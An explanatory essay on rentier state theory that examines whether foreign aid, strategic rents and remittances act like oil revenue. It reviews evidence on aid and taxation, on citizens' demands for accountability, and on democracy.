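# Foreign aid and other non-resource rents as tests of rentier state theory

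## The rentier argument and how money other than oil can test it

Rentier state theory is a political science theory about governments that live on income from abroad. It holds that such a government can fund itself without taxing its citizens, and that citizens who pay little or no tax have less reason to demand a say in how it governs. Scholars of the Middle East developed the theory from the 1970s onwards to explain why the region's oil-rich states had stayed authoritarian, and most of the evidence still comes from oil. But the argument is not specific to oil. Foreign aid, payments for military bases and the wages that migrants send home also bring in money from abroad. If the theory is right about why oil matters, it has implications for these too, as it would for AI if AI revenue could one day fund a state without its citizens.

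### What counts as rent

In economics, rent is the part of income that exceeds the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs 10 dollars to bring to market and sells for 70, the other 60 dollars are rent, which goes to whoever controls the well. When applied to governments, the term also covers money they receive without taxing their population's work and trade. An aid grant is therefore rent, even though nobody has sold anything.

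The modern meaning of "rentier state" goes back to the economist Hossein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 essay on Iran applied the term to states that regularly receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). The definition does not mention oil, and Mahdavy also counted other income as external rent, including the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal and payments to countries that let oil pipelines cross their territory.

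Seventeen years later, Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* collected the essays that made the term well known. Hazem Beblawi, an Egyptian economist who later became prime minister, wrote the definition that most later writers use. As Abdulla (1999) points out in *The State in Oil Rentier Economies*, Mahdavy had looked mainly at the state, and Beblawi shifted the emphasis to the economy around it. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) gives a rentier state four characteristics. Rents predominate in its economy. These rents come from abroad, because rent that one citizen pays another presupposes a productive economy at home. Few people take part in generating the income, while the rest only distribute or use it. The government is the main recipient. The third characteristic excludes a country that lives on tourism, as long as most of its people work for that income.

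Giacomo Luciani, the co-editor, added a distinction between productive states and allocative ones, which mainly distribute income from elsewhere. Ross credits Luciani's chapter with the argument about taxes and accountability. Beblawi made the same argument, writing that people who pay almost no tax are "far less demanding" about political participation. Beblawi also observed that an oil state's budget is a promise to spend with almost no taxation.

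Beblawi also described "semi-rentier" states that had little or no oil. Superpowers paid them for their position and friendship. Egypt received more Soviet aid than any other foreign country in the 1960s, and in the 1970s and 1980s Egypt and Israel were the top recipients of American aid. Such payments are strategic rent, meaning money a government receives for its location, alliance, bases or votes. Canal and pipeline fees also count, because the country is charging for its location. Jordan is a current example of a state that receives strategic rent. According to Daoud's *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, the United States has pledged it 1.45 billion dollars a year from 2023 to 2029, roughly 3 percent of Jordan's GDP.

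Remittances, the money that migrants send to households in their home country, fit the rentier argument less well, which makes them useful for testing it. Beblawi hesitated over them because the worker abroad earns the money by effort, but to the home country it resembles aid, since nothing goes out in return. He still included remittances and tourist spending in an estimate that about 45 percent of Egypt's GDP came from external sources, and added that most of this income went directly to the state. That claim is hard to reconcile with remittances, which go to families first, and Ross notes that Beblawi's own definition leaves them out.

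### Three premises and a conclusion

The claimed causal chain from outside revenue to unaccountable government, the rentier mechanism for short, rests on three premises:

1. Outside revenue replaces taxes.
2. Citizens who pay less tax demand less of their government.
3. Rulers spend the outside money on staying in power, through patronage or repression.

The conclusion is that government becomes less accountable and less democratic.

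The first two premises form a single path, which Ross calls the taxation effect. It is modeled on early modern England and France, where, on a common reading, monarchs who needed money had to grant representation in exchange for taxes. By this argument, a government that doesn't need taxes never has to make that bargain. The process seems to have run in reverse in Jordan, where a study by Laurie Brand, cited by Ross, linked the fall in foreign aid and remittances in the 1980s to growing pressure for political representation. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross also quotes, found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand an account of how governments used the money. Heavy taxes produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but these did not turn into pressure for democracy.

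Part of the difficulty is that the second premise has two readings, which Morrison distinguishes in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*. In the first, the more tax people pay, the more say they want in government. In the second, people demand representation when public services fall too low relative to their taxes. Cross-country tests that Ross published in 2004 supported the second reading but not the first.

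Under the third premise, a ruler may keep taxing exactly as before and use the outside money to hire supporters or equip the police, so the conclusion can be true even if the first premise is false. A study that finds taxes unchanged therefore doesn't refute the conclusion. Finding less democracy where outside revenue is high also doesn't, by itself, show that taxes played any part.

### Why oil alone cannot settle the matter

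The correlation between oil and authoritarian rule is well established. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical synthesis of 29 studies which found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy, and reports that no country with high oil and gas income has successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross sees no consensus on the mechanism. It is also unclear why other minerals do not show the same pattern. According to figures in an earlier article by Ross, Botswana's exports of non-fuel minerals equalled 35 percent of its GDP in the mid-1990s, slightly above the equivalent share for Saudi Arabia's oil exports. Botswana has nonetheless held multi-party elections since independence. One country cannot refute the theory, but if revenue alone harmed democracy, Botswana should be less democratic than it is.

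Oil is a difficult test of the argument because it affects a country in several ways besides providing revenue. The oil industry is an enclave, with few ties to the rest of the economy. In the Arab oil states that Beblawi described, 2 to 3 percent of the labour force worked in a sector that added 60 to 80 percent to GDP. A country can grow rich this way without most of its people going through the schooling and the move to towns that accompanied growth elsewhere. Under what Ross calls the modernization effect, which does not involve taxes, growth from oil fails to bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democratic government.

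Oil exports also push up the real value of the currency. Other exports then become harder to sell, cheap imports undercut local producers, and the oil sector bids up wages and other costs for everyone else. Manufacturing and farming shrink, and so, plausibly, do the classes that might have pressed the government for a voice. Swings in the oil price tempt governments to overspend in good years and force them to cut spending in bad ones, which can put a regime through repeated crises whatever its tax rate. Oil also attracts great powers, and a ruler may survive because a foreign patron provides arms and protection.

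Morrison (2009), in *What Can We Learn About the Management of Natural Resources*, replies that these side effects depend on how a government manages its revenue. A competent government can invest the proceeds so that other industries do not suffer, and it can save in good years for the bad ones. This is true, and it explains why some resource-rich countries have prospered, but it does not help much with the test. In a badly run oil state, the currency effect, the price swings and the lack of taxation occur together, and nobody can tell from that state alone which of them keeps the ruler in office.

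Geography makes the argument harder to test. Ten of the fifteen states most reliant on oil in Ross's figures are in the Middle East and North Africa, where virtually every government has been authoritarian since independence, so comparisons within the region cannot separate the effect of oil from that of religion or colonial history. Ross dealt with this regional problem by comparing 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. But a wider comparison does not separate the effect of oil revenue from the effects of the industry's enclave structure and price swings, which are present in Venezuela as well as Kuwait.

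### What the other kinds of money change

Morrison asks why, if revenue is what causes oil's effects, oil revenue should differ from other money that a government obtains from outside. Researchers can therefore test the argument with other kinds of money, which share some features of oil and lack others.

| Kind of money | Who pays | Who receives it first | What conditions come with it |
|---|---|---|---|
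| Oil | Foreign buyers | The government, mostly through state oil companies | None that concern domestic politics |
| Aid | Foreign governments and international organisations | Mostly the government; a small part goes to non-governmental organisations | Policies or projects of the donor's choosing, which donors often fail to enforce |
| Strategic rents | Foreign governments; for canals and pipelines, shipping and oil companies | The government | A service or loyalty abroad, such as passage, a base, an alliance or a vote |
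| Remittances | Migrants working abroad | Households | None on the government; the family decides how to spend the money |

For oil the prediction is the familiar one of low taxes, undemanding citizens and rulers who can afford to stay.

Like oil money, aid goes mainly to the government, but it does not come from an enclave industry. The test is imperfect because aid, like oil money, fluctuates and can raise the value of the currency, as Morrison notes. In the Muslim countries without oil, aid even moved with the oil price for decades because so much of it came from the Gulf. Ahmed (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unearned Foreign Income*, reports that Gulf donors supplied 13.5 percent of all aid between 1974 and 1994. If revenue is what matters, a dollar of aid should have the same effect as a dollar of oil money, provided that the aid is fungible, meaning that the government can in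 effect spend it as it likes. Even earmarked aid is often fungible, since a donor who pays for a school that the government would have built anyway frees the government's own money for something else, such as arms.

Where donors attach conditions and enforce them, the predicted harm should be smaller, and if the conditions concern elections or human rights, aid might even do some good. But donors do not reliably enforce conditions. Morrison gives reasons why they pay anyway: they want to support an ally, their own firms hold contracts under the aid programme, or the aid agency must spend its budget this year to receive the same amount next year. None of this is a reason to expect aid to harm democracy more than oil does. That claim goes beyond the theory and needs some further cause to explain it.

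Strategic rents should resemble oil revenue most closely, because the payer wants something abroad and has little reason to care how the ruler treats the population, though it may care a good deal whether the ruler stays in power. The conditions that matter concern foreign policy, as Egypt's case shows. Beblawi recounts that after Egypt's Camp David agreement with Israel, the Arab oil states dropped their financial commitments to Cairo and shifted them to Iraq, Syria and the Palestine Liberation Organization. In practice, the payer's motives distinguish strategic rent from aid, and the American money for Jordan counts as both. The natural test is therefore to compare aid to countries that matter strategically to the donor with aid to countries that do not, with more harm expected in the first group. A weakness of this test is that the patron provides protection along with the money.

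Remittances never enter the government's budget, so the government cannot use them to replace taxes or fund patronage. The simple form of the theory therefore predicts that remittances, unlike aid, will leave accountability unchanged or strengthen it, since families with their own income depend less on the state. Ahmed argues that the theory might still apply indirectly, because households use the money to buy their own health care and schooling, and the government then cuts its provision and spends the savings on patronage. If remittances entrenched rulers as aid does, but without this shift in spending, the cause would have to be something other than government revenue.

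### A budget of 100

An invented example shows how demanding the first premise is. A government has a budget of 100, with 60 from taxes and 40 from fees and loans. A foreign state then starts paying it 30 a year, with no conditions.

The government can cut taxes from 60 to 30 and go on spending 100. It can keep taxes at 60 and spend 130. Or it can leave taxes and spending unchanged and put the 30 into a fund. Mixtures are probably more common than any one of these alone.

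The first premise applies only if the government uses the 30 to cut taxes. If it spends the 30 instead, citizens still pay 60 and, if they respond to the level of taxation, have as much reason to complain as before. The ruler may be more secure because the money pays for government jobs or soldiers, but that effect falls under the third premise. Under the value-for-money reading, higher spending can also quiet citizens without a tax cut, as long as the 30 goes on services that people want. Before the payment, citizens received 100 in spending for 60 in taxes, or 1.67 for each unit they paid. The tax cut raises this figure to 3.33, while the extra spending raises it to 2.17.

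Saving mostly postpones the choice. If the government invests the fund abroad, it later receives the returns as outside revenue. Some rulers intend this. Daoud quotes the Saudi crown prince, who wants investments to become the source of the government's revenue.

How a government uses outside money may depend on whom it fears. In Morrison's model, wealthy elites who resent taxation threaten democracies, while poorer citizens who want more from the state threaten dictatorships. Democracies would therefore use outside money to lower taxes on the rich, and dictatorships would use it to raise social spending. Unlike the rentier argument, the model implies that this money makes both democracies and dictatorships more stable.

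Checking the first premise against real budgets raises another difficulty. Suppose the same government, with a growing population to serve, was about to raise taxes from 60 to 90 but dropped the plan when the foreign money arrived. Citizens still pay 60, so tax receipts are the same as last year's, even though outside revenue has replaced 30 in taxes. The right comparison is with the taxes the government would have raised without the money, which no budget records.

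## Whether aid replaces taxes and quiets citizens

Donors supply a substantial part of government revenue in much of sub-Saharan Africa, so if outside money replaces taxes anywhere, it should do so there. Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006), in *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?*, applied the rentier argument to the region and concluded that large aid flows can weaken the institutions that donors hope to build.

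The argument treats aid as a subsidy. Collecting taxes costs money and makes enemies, and a government that can pay its bills from grants has less reason to do it. Officials come to answer to donors, and citizens stop pressing a legislature that no longer decides much. Over time the government loses the incentive to invest in effective public institutions, because it can manage without them. Only the first part of the argument concerns taxes, and officials could come to answer to donors rather than voters even where taxes had not fallen.

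Moss and colleagues drew this from a review of existing evidence and stated it as a possibility. Their caution is warranted because poverty alone can make aid appear to replace taxes. A very poor country collects little tax because its people have little to tax, and it receives a lot of aid because it is poor. High aid and low taxes would then go together even if aid had no effect on taxes.

Moss and colleagues thought some kinds of aid would mostly avoid the problem: money for eradicating endemic diseases, peacekeeping, regional or global public goods, and debt relief. Debt relief is an odd item on this list because it is about as fungible as aid can be. A government that no longer has to make repayments can spend the money as it likes.

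### Tax revenue when aid rises

To estimate what a government would have collected without aid, economists follow many countries over time and test whether tax revenue falls when aid rises, after adjusting for income, trade and the shares of farming and industry in the economy. In 2004 Sanjeev Gupta and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported that, across 107 countries, grants were associated with lower domestic revenue and loans with higher revenue. This fits the rentier argument fairly well, because a loan is only partly free money and the government will need taxes to repay it.

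Whether aid appears to reduce tax revenue depends on the years studied and on whether taxes are compared with aid from the same year or earlier years. Clist and Morrissey (2011), in *Aid and tax revenue*, studied 82 developing countries from 1970 to 2005 and found no robust negative effect of grants or loans, apart from a correlation within the same year. That correlation is hard to interpret because a drought or war may both reduce tax receipts and lead donors to send emergency grants. Comparing taxes with aid from earlier years reduces this problem, and when Clist and Morrissey did so, the negative correlation disappeared. They also found some evidence that grants had raised tax revenue since the mid-1980s.

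In 2012 Dora Benedek and colleagues, also at the IMF, used newer data and different methods to revive the claim that grants reduce taxes. Clist (2014), in *Foreign Aid And Domestic Taxation*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2016, could not reproduce their result, even with the tax data they shared with him. The file had no tax figures for six countries in the published analysis. More seriously, the tax variable combined several sources with different definitions of tax, and the largest source counted all government revenue, apparently including aid. When a country's figures came from the same source two years running, tax as a share of GDP differed by 1.3 percent on average. When the source changed, the average difference was 4.9 percent. If the effect of aid is estimated from year-to-year changes, these jumps will be counted as changes in taxation.

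Counting aid as tax makes measured tax rise with aid, so it cannot by itself explain a negative link between the two. But the sources also disagreed. When Clist analysed them separately, more aid went with lower taxes in one dataset covering 19 countries and with higher taxes in another covering 31. He also could not reproduce his own earlier finding of a change in the mid-1980s, and suspected that it too had come from joining incompatible data.

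In *Aid and Taxation*, Morrissey, Prichard and Torrance (2014) used a new data set from the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) and could not reproduce either of the IMF findings. They found no consistent relationship between aid and taxes. Where one appeared, it was usually positive, but it was often weak and changed with the method.

The size of the estimates matters more than their sign. In one of Clist's estimates, extra aid worth 1 percent of GDP is associated with about 0.5 percent more tax revenue, an effect he could not distinguish statistically from zero. A country that collects 15 percent of GDP in tax would then collect about 15.1 percent. Benedek and colleagues estimate that the same amount of aid lowers tax revenue by about 0.7 percent, which would take that country to 14.9 percent. Even if they are right, an additional dollar of aid replaces only about ten cents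 of tax. At that rate, the government with the invented budget of 100 would cut taxes from 60 to 57 when it received 30 from abroad, whereas full replacement would mean cutting them to 30.

These findings do not fully rule out the aid-institutions paradox, which concerns a country's failure to build tax offices and parliaments over decades, because most of the studies relate taxes to aid over much shorter periods. Still, if governments commonly used aid in place of taxes, the effect should eventually appear in their tax receipts, and on average it does not in some forty years of data.

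### Telling citizens where the money comes from

Researchers can test the second premise more directly by randomly varying what citizens hear or pay. In one such test, *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues surveyed 3,186 Ugandans in 2014 and 3,653 Ghanaians in 2015. Both countries depend on taxes, aid and oil, but Uganda depends more on aid and Ghana more on oil. Interviewers told each person that a large sum was coming over the next few years and was supposed to improve people's lives. Within each country the amount was the same, and only the source varied: taxes on wages and purchases, oil, foreign aid to the government, or foreign aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

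Everyone could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or give a watchdog group part of what they had just received for taking the survey (about 2.40 dollars in Ghana and 40 cents in Uganda). Slightly more than half in each country signed the petition in their own name, and about half donated. But people who had heard about taxes were no more likely to act than people who had heard about oil or aid, and they did not expect politicians to misuse the money any less.

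Some 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference between the three sources, though they should have noticed if voters watched tax money more closely. The only contrast was in how the money was delivered. Ugandans were more willing to act over aid that went to NGOs and thought it safer from misuse, though de la Cuesta and colleagues suspect that asking people to donate to NGOs contributed to the greater willingness to act.

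They also looked for the tax effect among people unhappy with public services, where the value-for-money reading of the second premise predicts it, but they did not find it there either.

This is good evidence against the idea that people guard public money more closely when they know it comes from taxes. It is weaker evidence about taxation itself, because whether Ugandans in the study heard about oil or taxes had no effect on how much tax they paid.

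The research group also compared aid with oil in six experiments between 2014 and 2018. Two of them draw on the surveys just described, so they add little independent evidence. Three were laboratory games. In the last, interviewers told Ugandans how much aid or oil money the country had received over ten years and how much that would have been for each village and household. People who heard about aid revised their estimate of its share in the budget, but this did not change how willing they were to write to an official or support a good-governance group. Aid and oil had much the same effect in all six experiments, as the rentier argument predicts. But the argument also predicts that both should make people less politically active, and in the last experiment neither group was less active than a control group that had heard nothing.

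### Asking citizens to pay

Taxes do seem to affect citizens' political behavior when people feel them. In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) studied 1,863 Indonesians as part of a public awareness campaign. Some did an exercise that simulated paying tax, while others learned about windfall government revenue. The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and take political action against the incumbent. In 2022, other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to the paper's entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

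When people also learned how the government had spent the money, the windfall group cared just as much about misuse as the tax group. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012), the dissertation behind the article, distinguishes citizens who lack the will to restrain politicians from citizens who lack the information to do it. Paler's experiment suggests that will and information are connected, because paying tax may make people look for information about spending. If so, a government or newspaper that publishes the accounts could produce some of the same vigilance without any tax.

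The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from a real property tax in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central set out to collect the tax across the city, where almost nobody had paid it before. Jonathan Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, could measure the effect of collection because the government chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to start with. In those neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, registered owners, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked for payment on the spot. Elsewhere, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves.

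The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent. To see whether people also became more politically active, Weigel counted who came to town hall meetings with officials and who handed in an evaluation of the provincial government at a drop box downtown. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income, counting transport and lost time. The effect had not faded when Weigel measured it, on average eight months after the collectors' visits.

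Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people who paid were no more likely to take part than those who did not. Participation was associated with being on the register and not paying. This does not fit the usual account, in which people who pay tax want something in return. Weigel reads it as bargaining. The request for tax gave people something to withhold, and many used the meetings to say what they wanted before they would pay. One said, "Erosion threatens our neighborhoods, and the government does nothing," and asked why they should pay. Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, since some people who had already paid also came to the meetings. Residents may also have concluded from the collectors' visits that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth petitioning.

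It is less clear how far the Kananga results apply to countries with established taxes. ICTD points out that many residents were being asked for property tax for the first time, and that their interest might fade as they got used to it. The experiment also introduced a tax where there had been practically none, whereas the rentier argument concerns governments that need fewer taxes because they receive money from abroad. People who have learned to make demands may keep making them after tax collection stops.

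### Hidden taxes and a sense of ownership

Taxes roused people in Kananga but not in the surveys of Ghana and Uganda. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), the published version of the survey study, offers two possible explanations. Much of the tax people pay in Ghana and Uganda is value-added tax (VAT), which is included in prices, so they may not notice paying it. They may also regard all public money as theirs, whatever its source.

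*Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues 2020) tests the first explanation. It argues that a tax makes people demanding only if they feel the loss and see the money go to the government. Income and property taxes keep reminding people of both. A new VAT does too at first, and Ghana's set off widespread protests, but shoppers get used to the higher prices, and the shopkeeper hands over the money. In laboratory experiments in Uganda, a tax on purchases made people as willing to punish a leader as a direct tax did when both were equally visible. The effect shrank when the experimenters hid the purchase tax. Few Ugandans pay the more visible direct taxes, and only 7.5 percent of those surveyed said they paid income tax.

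But if hidden taxes were the whole explanation, people who pay visible taxes should have reacted more strongly in the original surveys. The researchers found no difference between taxpayers and others, though their check was rough. In Ghana they counted people who reported paying sales tax as well as income tax, and in Uganda, where they had not asked about tax payments, they used wealth instead.

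The second explanation is about what people feel entitled to. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Owning It* with a game adapted from earlier work by Lucy Martin. Her theory is that taxation raises people's expectations and so makes them less tolerant of bad government. In the game, one player, the leader, divides a fund of 10 coins between herself and a citizen. The citizen decides beforehand the smallest amount he will accept. If the leader offers less, he pays one coin and she loses four, so he gets no material benefit from punishing her.

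In the tax version, the citizen earns 10 coins and pays 5 in tax, which the experimenters double to make the leader's fund. In the other versions, he earns 5 coins and the fund comes from aid, oil or an unexplained grant. Either way, he has 5 coins left and the leader has 10 to divide, so the only difference is the 5 coins he paid in tax. Taxed citizens in Kampala demanded 0.42 coins more. The effect is modest, since the average demand ranged from 4.3 to 5.4 coins across versions.

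The experimenters then left out the tax and told some citizens that 5 of the 10 coins were their own share of the country's oil money. These citizens demanded 0.44 coins more, about the same as if they had paid tax. When the money was described as aid, the increase was 0.40 coins. Telling people that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans did not have this effect, so people apparently have to feel that the share is their own. A field experiment in a survey of 2,514 Ugandans had similar results, although its main analysis covers only heads of household.

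These results weaken the second premise as a claim about revenue, because they show that people can become as protective of oil and aid money as of their own taxes. They do not show that people already are, since the extra demands appeared only after someone had told them that part of the money was theirs. A leader can encourage the opposite feeling, as when Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, spoke of "my oil". A sense of ownership may also be harder to create elsewhere. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado et al. (2024) found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over local taxes than over the fees, although low awareness of taxes limited their sense of owning tax revenue.

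If it matters so much whether people notice a tax, total tax revenue is a poor measure of how aid affects accountability. The World Bank and other development organisations have promoted VAT to help weak states raise more money. A government that took this advice could receive more aid and collect more tax while fewer citizens notice that they are paying. Uganda's government has moved in this direction for electoral reasons, abolishing head taxes, many property taxes and some other direct taxes before elections. Some observers cited in *Owning It* believe that Ugandans have demanded less of their government as a result.

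## Foreign aid, strategic payments and democracy

Even though aid has not replaced taxes on average, it could still make governments less democratic by paying for patronage or repression. Researchers have tested whether countries that receive more aid lose democracy or fail to gain it. The best-known study found that they do, and that aid harms democracy more than oil does. Most later work disagrees, but even the critics find that aid harms democracy when donors use it to secure an ally.

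### The curse of aid

Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol studied 108 countries that received aid between 1960 and 1999 in *The curse of aid*, a 2005 working paper that became a journal article in 2008. They tried to explain how much each country's democracy score changed over each five-year period. The scores come from a 0-to-10 version of Polity, a widely used democracy rating. Coups and elections can change a score sharply. Niger's fell from 8 to 0 after a coup in 1996, and Indonesia's rose from 0 to 8 after Suharto's regime collapsed.

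The explanatory variables are aid as a share of GDP, oil revenue as a share of GDP, sudden changes in export prices relative to import prices, and the score at the start of the period. The starting score matters because a country at 9 can fall further than a country at 1.

Djankov and colleagues added to the rentier argument about taxpayers by arguing that officials who profit from aid have a reason to shut their rivals out. Aid can be a large part of what a government has to spend. In Burkina Faso in the late 1980s, for instance, it equaled two-thirds of the government's budget, though only 8 percent of GDP. The study does not test the two explanations separately, so its results bear only on the rentier argument's conclusion, not on its reasoning about taxpayers.

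In the main estimate, extra aid worth 1 percent of GDP lowers the democracy score by 0.16 points over five years. A country that receives more aid than three-quarters of the sample, as Bolivia and Senegal roughly did, loses 0.60 points. Adjusting for population raises the loss to 0.95 points. These figures come from the 2005 version, while the 2008 article gives a range of 0.5 to almost 1 point. Many countries' scores do not change at all in five years, so the average loss is easier to understand as a risk. One coup like Niger's among thirteen countries would lower their average score by about 0.6 points.

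### How much worse than oil

Oil revenue at its own 75th percentile lowers the score by only 0.02 points. The claim that aid is "a bigger curse than oil" rests on this comparison, which sets a large amount of aid against a small amount of oil revenue. Judging from the estimates, the 75th percentile is a little under 4 percent of GDP for aid but only about 1 percent for oil, because most countries in the sample have little oil. The gap is smaller when aid and oil revenue are compared at the same share of GDP.

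| What is compared | Change in score from aid | Change in score from oil | Aid relative to oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75th percentile of each, over five years | −0.60 | −0.02 | 30 times |
| 1 percent of GDP, over five years | −0.16 | −0.02 | about 8 times |
| 1 percent of GDP, 1960–1999, slopes in the charts | −0.96 | −0.20 | about 5 times |
| 1 percent of GDP, 1960–1999, main long-run regression | −0.67 | −0.19 | about 3.5 times |

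The long-run figures are the fairest of these, partly because the five-year effect of oil is so small that rounding alone changes the ratio a good deal. But they still understate oil's harm to democracy. The long-run sample has only 57 countries and excludes Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, the two most oil-dependent countries in the study. Democracy scores also cannot fall below zero, as Djankov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, so they cannot register any decline in an oil-rich autocracy that starts at zero.

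The same limit makes their estimate of how much aid would eliminate democracy hard to take literally. They calculate that a country that started at the average level of democracy would end with none if aid averaged 1.9 percent of GDP over the forty years, whereas oil revenue would have to average 12.2 percent to have the same effect. Mali received aid worth about 7 percent of GDP a year between 1970 and 1999 and still scored 6 out of 10 for democracy in 1997.

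The effect of oil is also not statistically distinguishable from zero in one of the three main five-year estimates, or when the estimate relies on changes within countries. When the outcome is the number of decision-makers who must agree before policy can change, oil has no clear negative effect in any version, while aid does. Since many other studies find that oil harms democracy, aid may appear to be "a bigger curse than oil" partly because this study measured the oil curse poorly. The finding that aid did any harm matters more for the rentier argument than the comparison with oil.

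### Whether poverty could explain the result

Donors may send more aid to countries whose institutions are already getting worse, which would make aid look harmful even if it had no effect. To address this, Djankov and colleagues used instruments, which are variables that shift aid but should affect democracy only through aid. Their instruments were a country's earlier income and population, and markers for places where donors had special interests: sub-Saharan Africa, the Franc Zone (African countries with currencies tied to the French franc), Egypt and Central America.

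The method first predicts each country's aid from the instruments and the other variables in the analysis, then tests whether countries with high predicted aid lost democracy. If a donor sent extra money because of a coup, the test leaves that money out, because the prediction uses no information about the coup.

The main weakness is the use of income as an instrument for aid. Richer societies may become democratic for reasons unrelated to aid, as the modernization argument holds, and income would then not be a valid instrument. Jones and Tarp (2015), in *Does foreign aid harm political institutions?*, call the assumption that past income affects institutions only through aid a strong one. Population could also affect institutions directly, for instance by changing how easily a government can tax.

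Djankov and colleagues responded by citing research in which the link between income and democracy disappears after adjustment for factors that shape both. They also moved income, and then population, into the main equation to test for a direct effect. Neither had a statistically significant effect.

This helps, but not as much as they suggest. With income in the main equation, the estimated harm from aid falls by about a third, from 0.16 to 0.11 points, and is only marginally significant in one of the two versions. The estimate then depends on population and the regional markers, and being in Central America or sub-Saharan Africa during the Cold War surely affected a country's politics in ways other than through aid. The instruments do pass a standard test of whether they give similar estimates, but instruments that all track poverty or conflict could give similar estimates that are all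 wrong.

Jones and Tarp also note that the model leaves out fixed differences between countries, such as their colonial history. Djankov and colleagues still found a loss of 0.14 to 0.16 points in a separate estimate that removes such differences. This is probably the best evidence that poverty alone does not explain their result.

### A donor's choice between two kinds of aid

If donors can control how a government uses aid, then aid need not work like oil revenue. This is the argument of Sarah Bermeo (2015), in *Aid Is Not Oil*. Her model concerns a democratic donor that wants a favour, such as a vote at the United Nations, from a government that is not democratic. The donor can pay in fungible aid or in nonfungible aid, which pays only for things that the government would not have bought. The donor's payoff from the deal is

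U = ω + θ + S(R − F − N) − βF

Here ω is the value of the favour, and θ is the additional value if the recipient is strategically important, and zero otherwise. F is fungible aid and N is nonfungible aid. S(R − F − N) is what the donor gets from spending the rest of its resources R on other things. The last term is the donor's loss from helping a dictator stay in power, which only fungible aid causes, and β measures how much the donor minds.

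The recipient prefers fungible aid, so the donor needs less of it to buy the same favour. Suppose the favour costs either 2 units of fungible aid or 3 units of nonfungible aid, and each unit costs the donor 1 in forgone spending. If β is 0.4, fungible aid costs the donor 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 and is cheaper. If β is 0.6, it costs 3.2, and the donor does better to spend 3 on the vaccination programme or another project the government would not have funded.

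On this account, most poor countries became less useful to Western donors when the Cold War ended, so ω fell and donors dropped some deals, most likely those that needed the most fungible aid. Donors also began to care more about democracy, so β rose. Aid should therefore have done less to protect dictators after about 1990. Oil revenue should show no such change, because oil buyers don't choose how the government spends the money.

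Bermeo tested this on 129 developing countries from 1973 to 2010. She counted a democratic change whenever a country's Polity score, on the −10 to 10 scale, rose by three points or more in a year. This happened in 4 to 5 percent of cases both during and after the Cold War. She related these changes to aid per person from democratic donors two years earlier, adjusting for oil wealth, income, growth and past democratic changes.

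During the Cold War, countries that received more aid were less likely to move towards democracy. From 1993 onwards, the estimated effect of aid is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two periods is unlikely to be due to chance. More oil was still associated with less democratic change after the Cold War. When Bermeo compared each country with itself over time, the pattern for aid held, but the oil effect mostly became too weak to detect.

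The results are good evidence that aid and oil have different effects, but weaker evidence that fungibility is the reason, because the test doesn't measure how fungible each country's aid was. Donors seem to try to limit fungibility, for example by bypassing badly run governments. Aid for schools also frees none of a government's money if it would not have built any schools itself. But the effects of aid would also diverge from those of oil if donors kept giving equally fungible aid and threatened to stop it unless the government held elections.

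### Old data, split at the Cold War

Morrison's article on nontax revenue pooled grants, income from state-owned companies and other outside money, on the grounds that they all make regimes more stable. Bermeo reproduced the result exactly with Morrison's data, which cover 1973 to 2001, and then split the data into two periods. Grants had a clear stabilising effect before 1989 and none that she could detect after 1991. Income from state-owned companies, which include oil companies, had a clear effect only after 1991.

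She also found problems in the data. The figures for grants include large sums for rich countries that do not receive aid in the usual sense, and leave out aid in kind. Missing data remove about two-thirds of the possible cases, and not at random. These faults make both Morrison's pooled result and the split results less reliable. Income from state companies also had no visible effect during the Cold War, which is a problem for the rentier argument because it does not explain why such income would begin to protect regimes only in the 1990s.

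Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith wrote in 2010 that "free resources" such as oil and aid help leaders stay in power. Bermeo raises a simpler objection to their work, which is that in their own tables the effect holds for oil but is close to zero for aid.

### Why the studies disagree about the 1990s

Djankov and colleagues report that their result also holds for 1989 to 1999, though the working paper gives no figures for it. This is hard to check because the replication files for the 2008 article are unavailable, as its authors confirmed to Bermeo.

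The choice of years may account for part of the disagreement. A sample that starts in 1989 includes aid that donors committed before the Soviet Union fell, whereas Bermeo leaves out 1991 and 1992 and continues for eleven more years. The studies also measure aid differently. Unlike aid per person, aid as a share of GDP rises when an economy collapses, even if donors send no more money. Because a collapse can also bring down an elected government, the GDP measure can link aid to democratic failures that aid did not cause.

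Bermeo's main test covers only moves towards democracy, so it would miss any tendency of aid to weaken democracy where it already exists. This cannot be the whole explanation, because her comparisons within countries count losses of democracy as well as gains and still show no harm after the Cold War.

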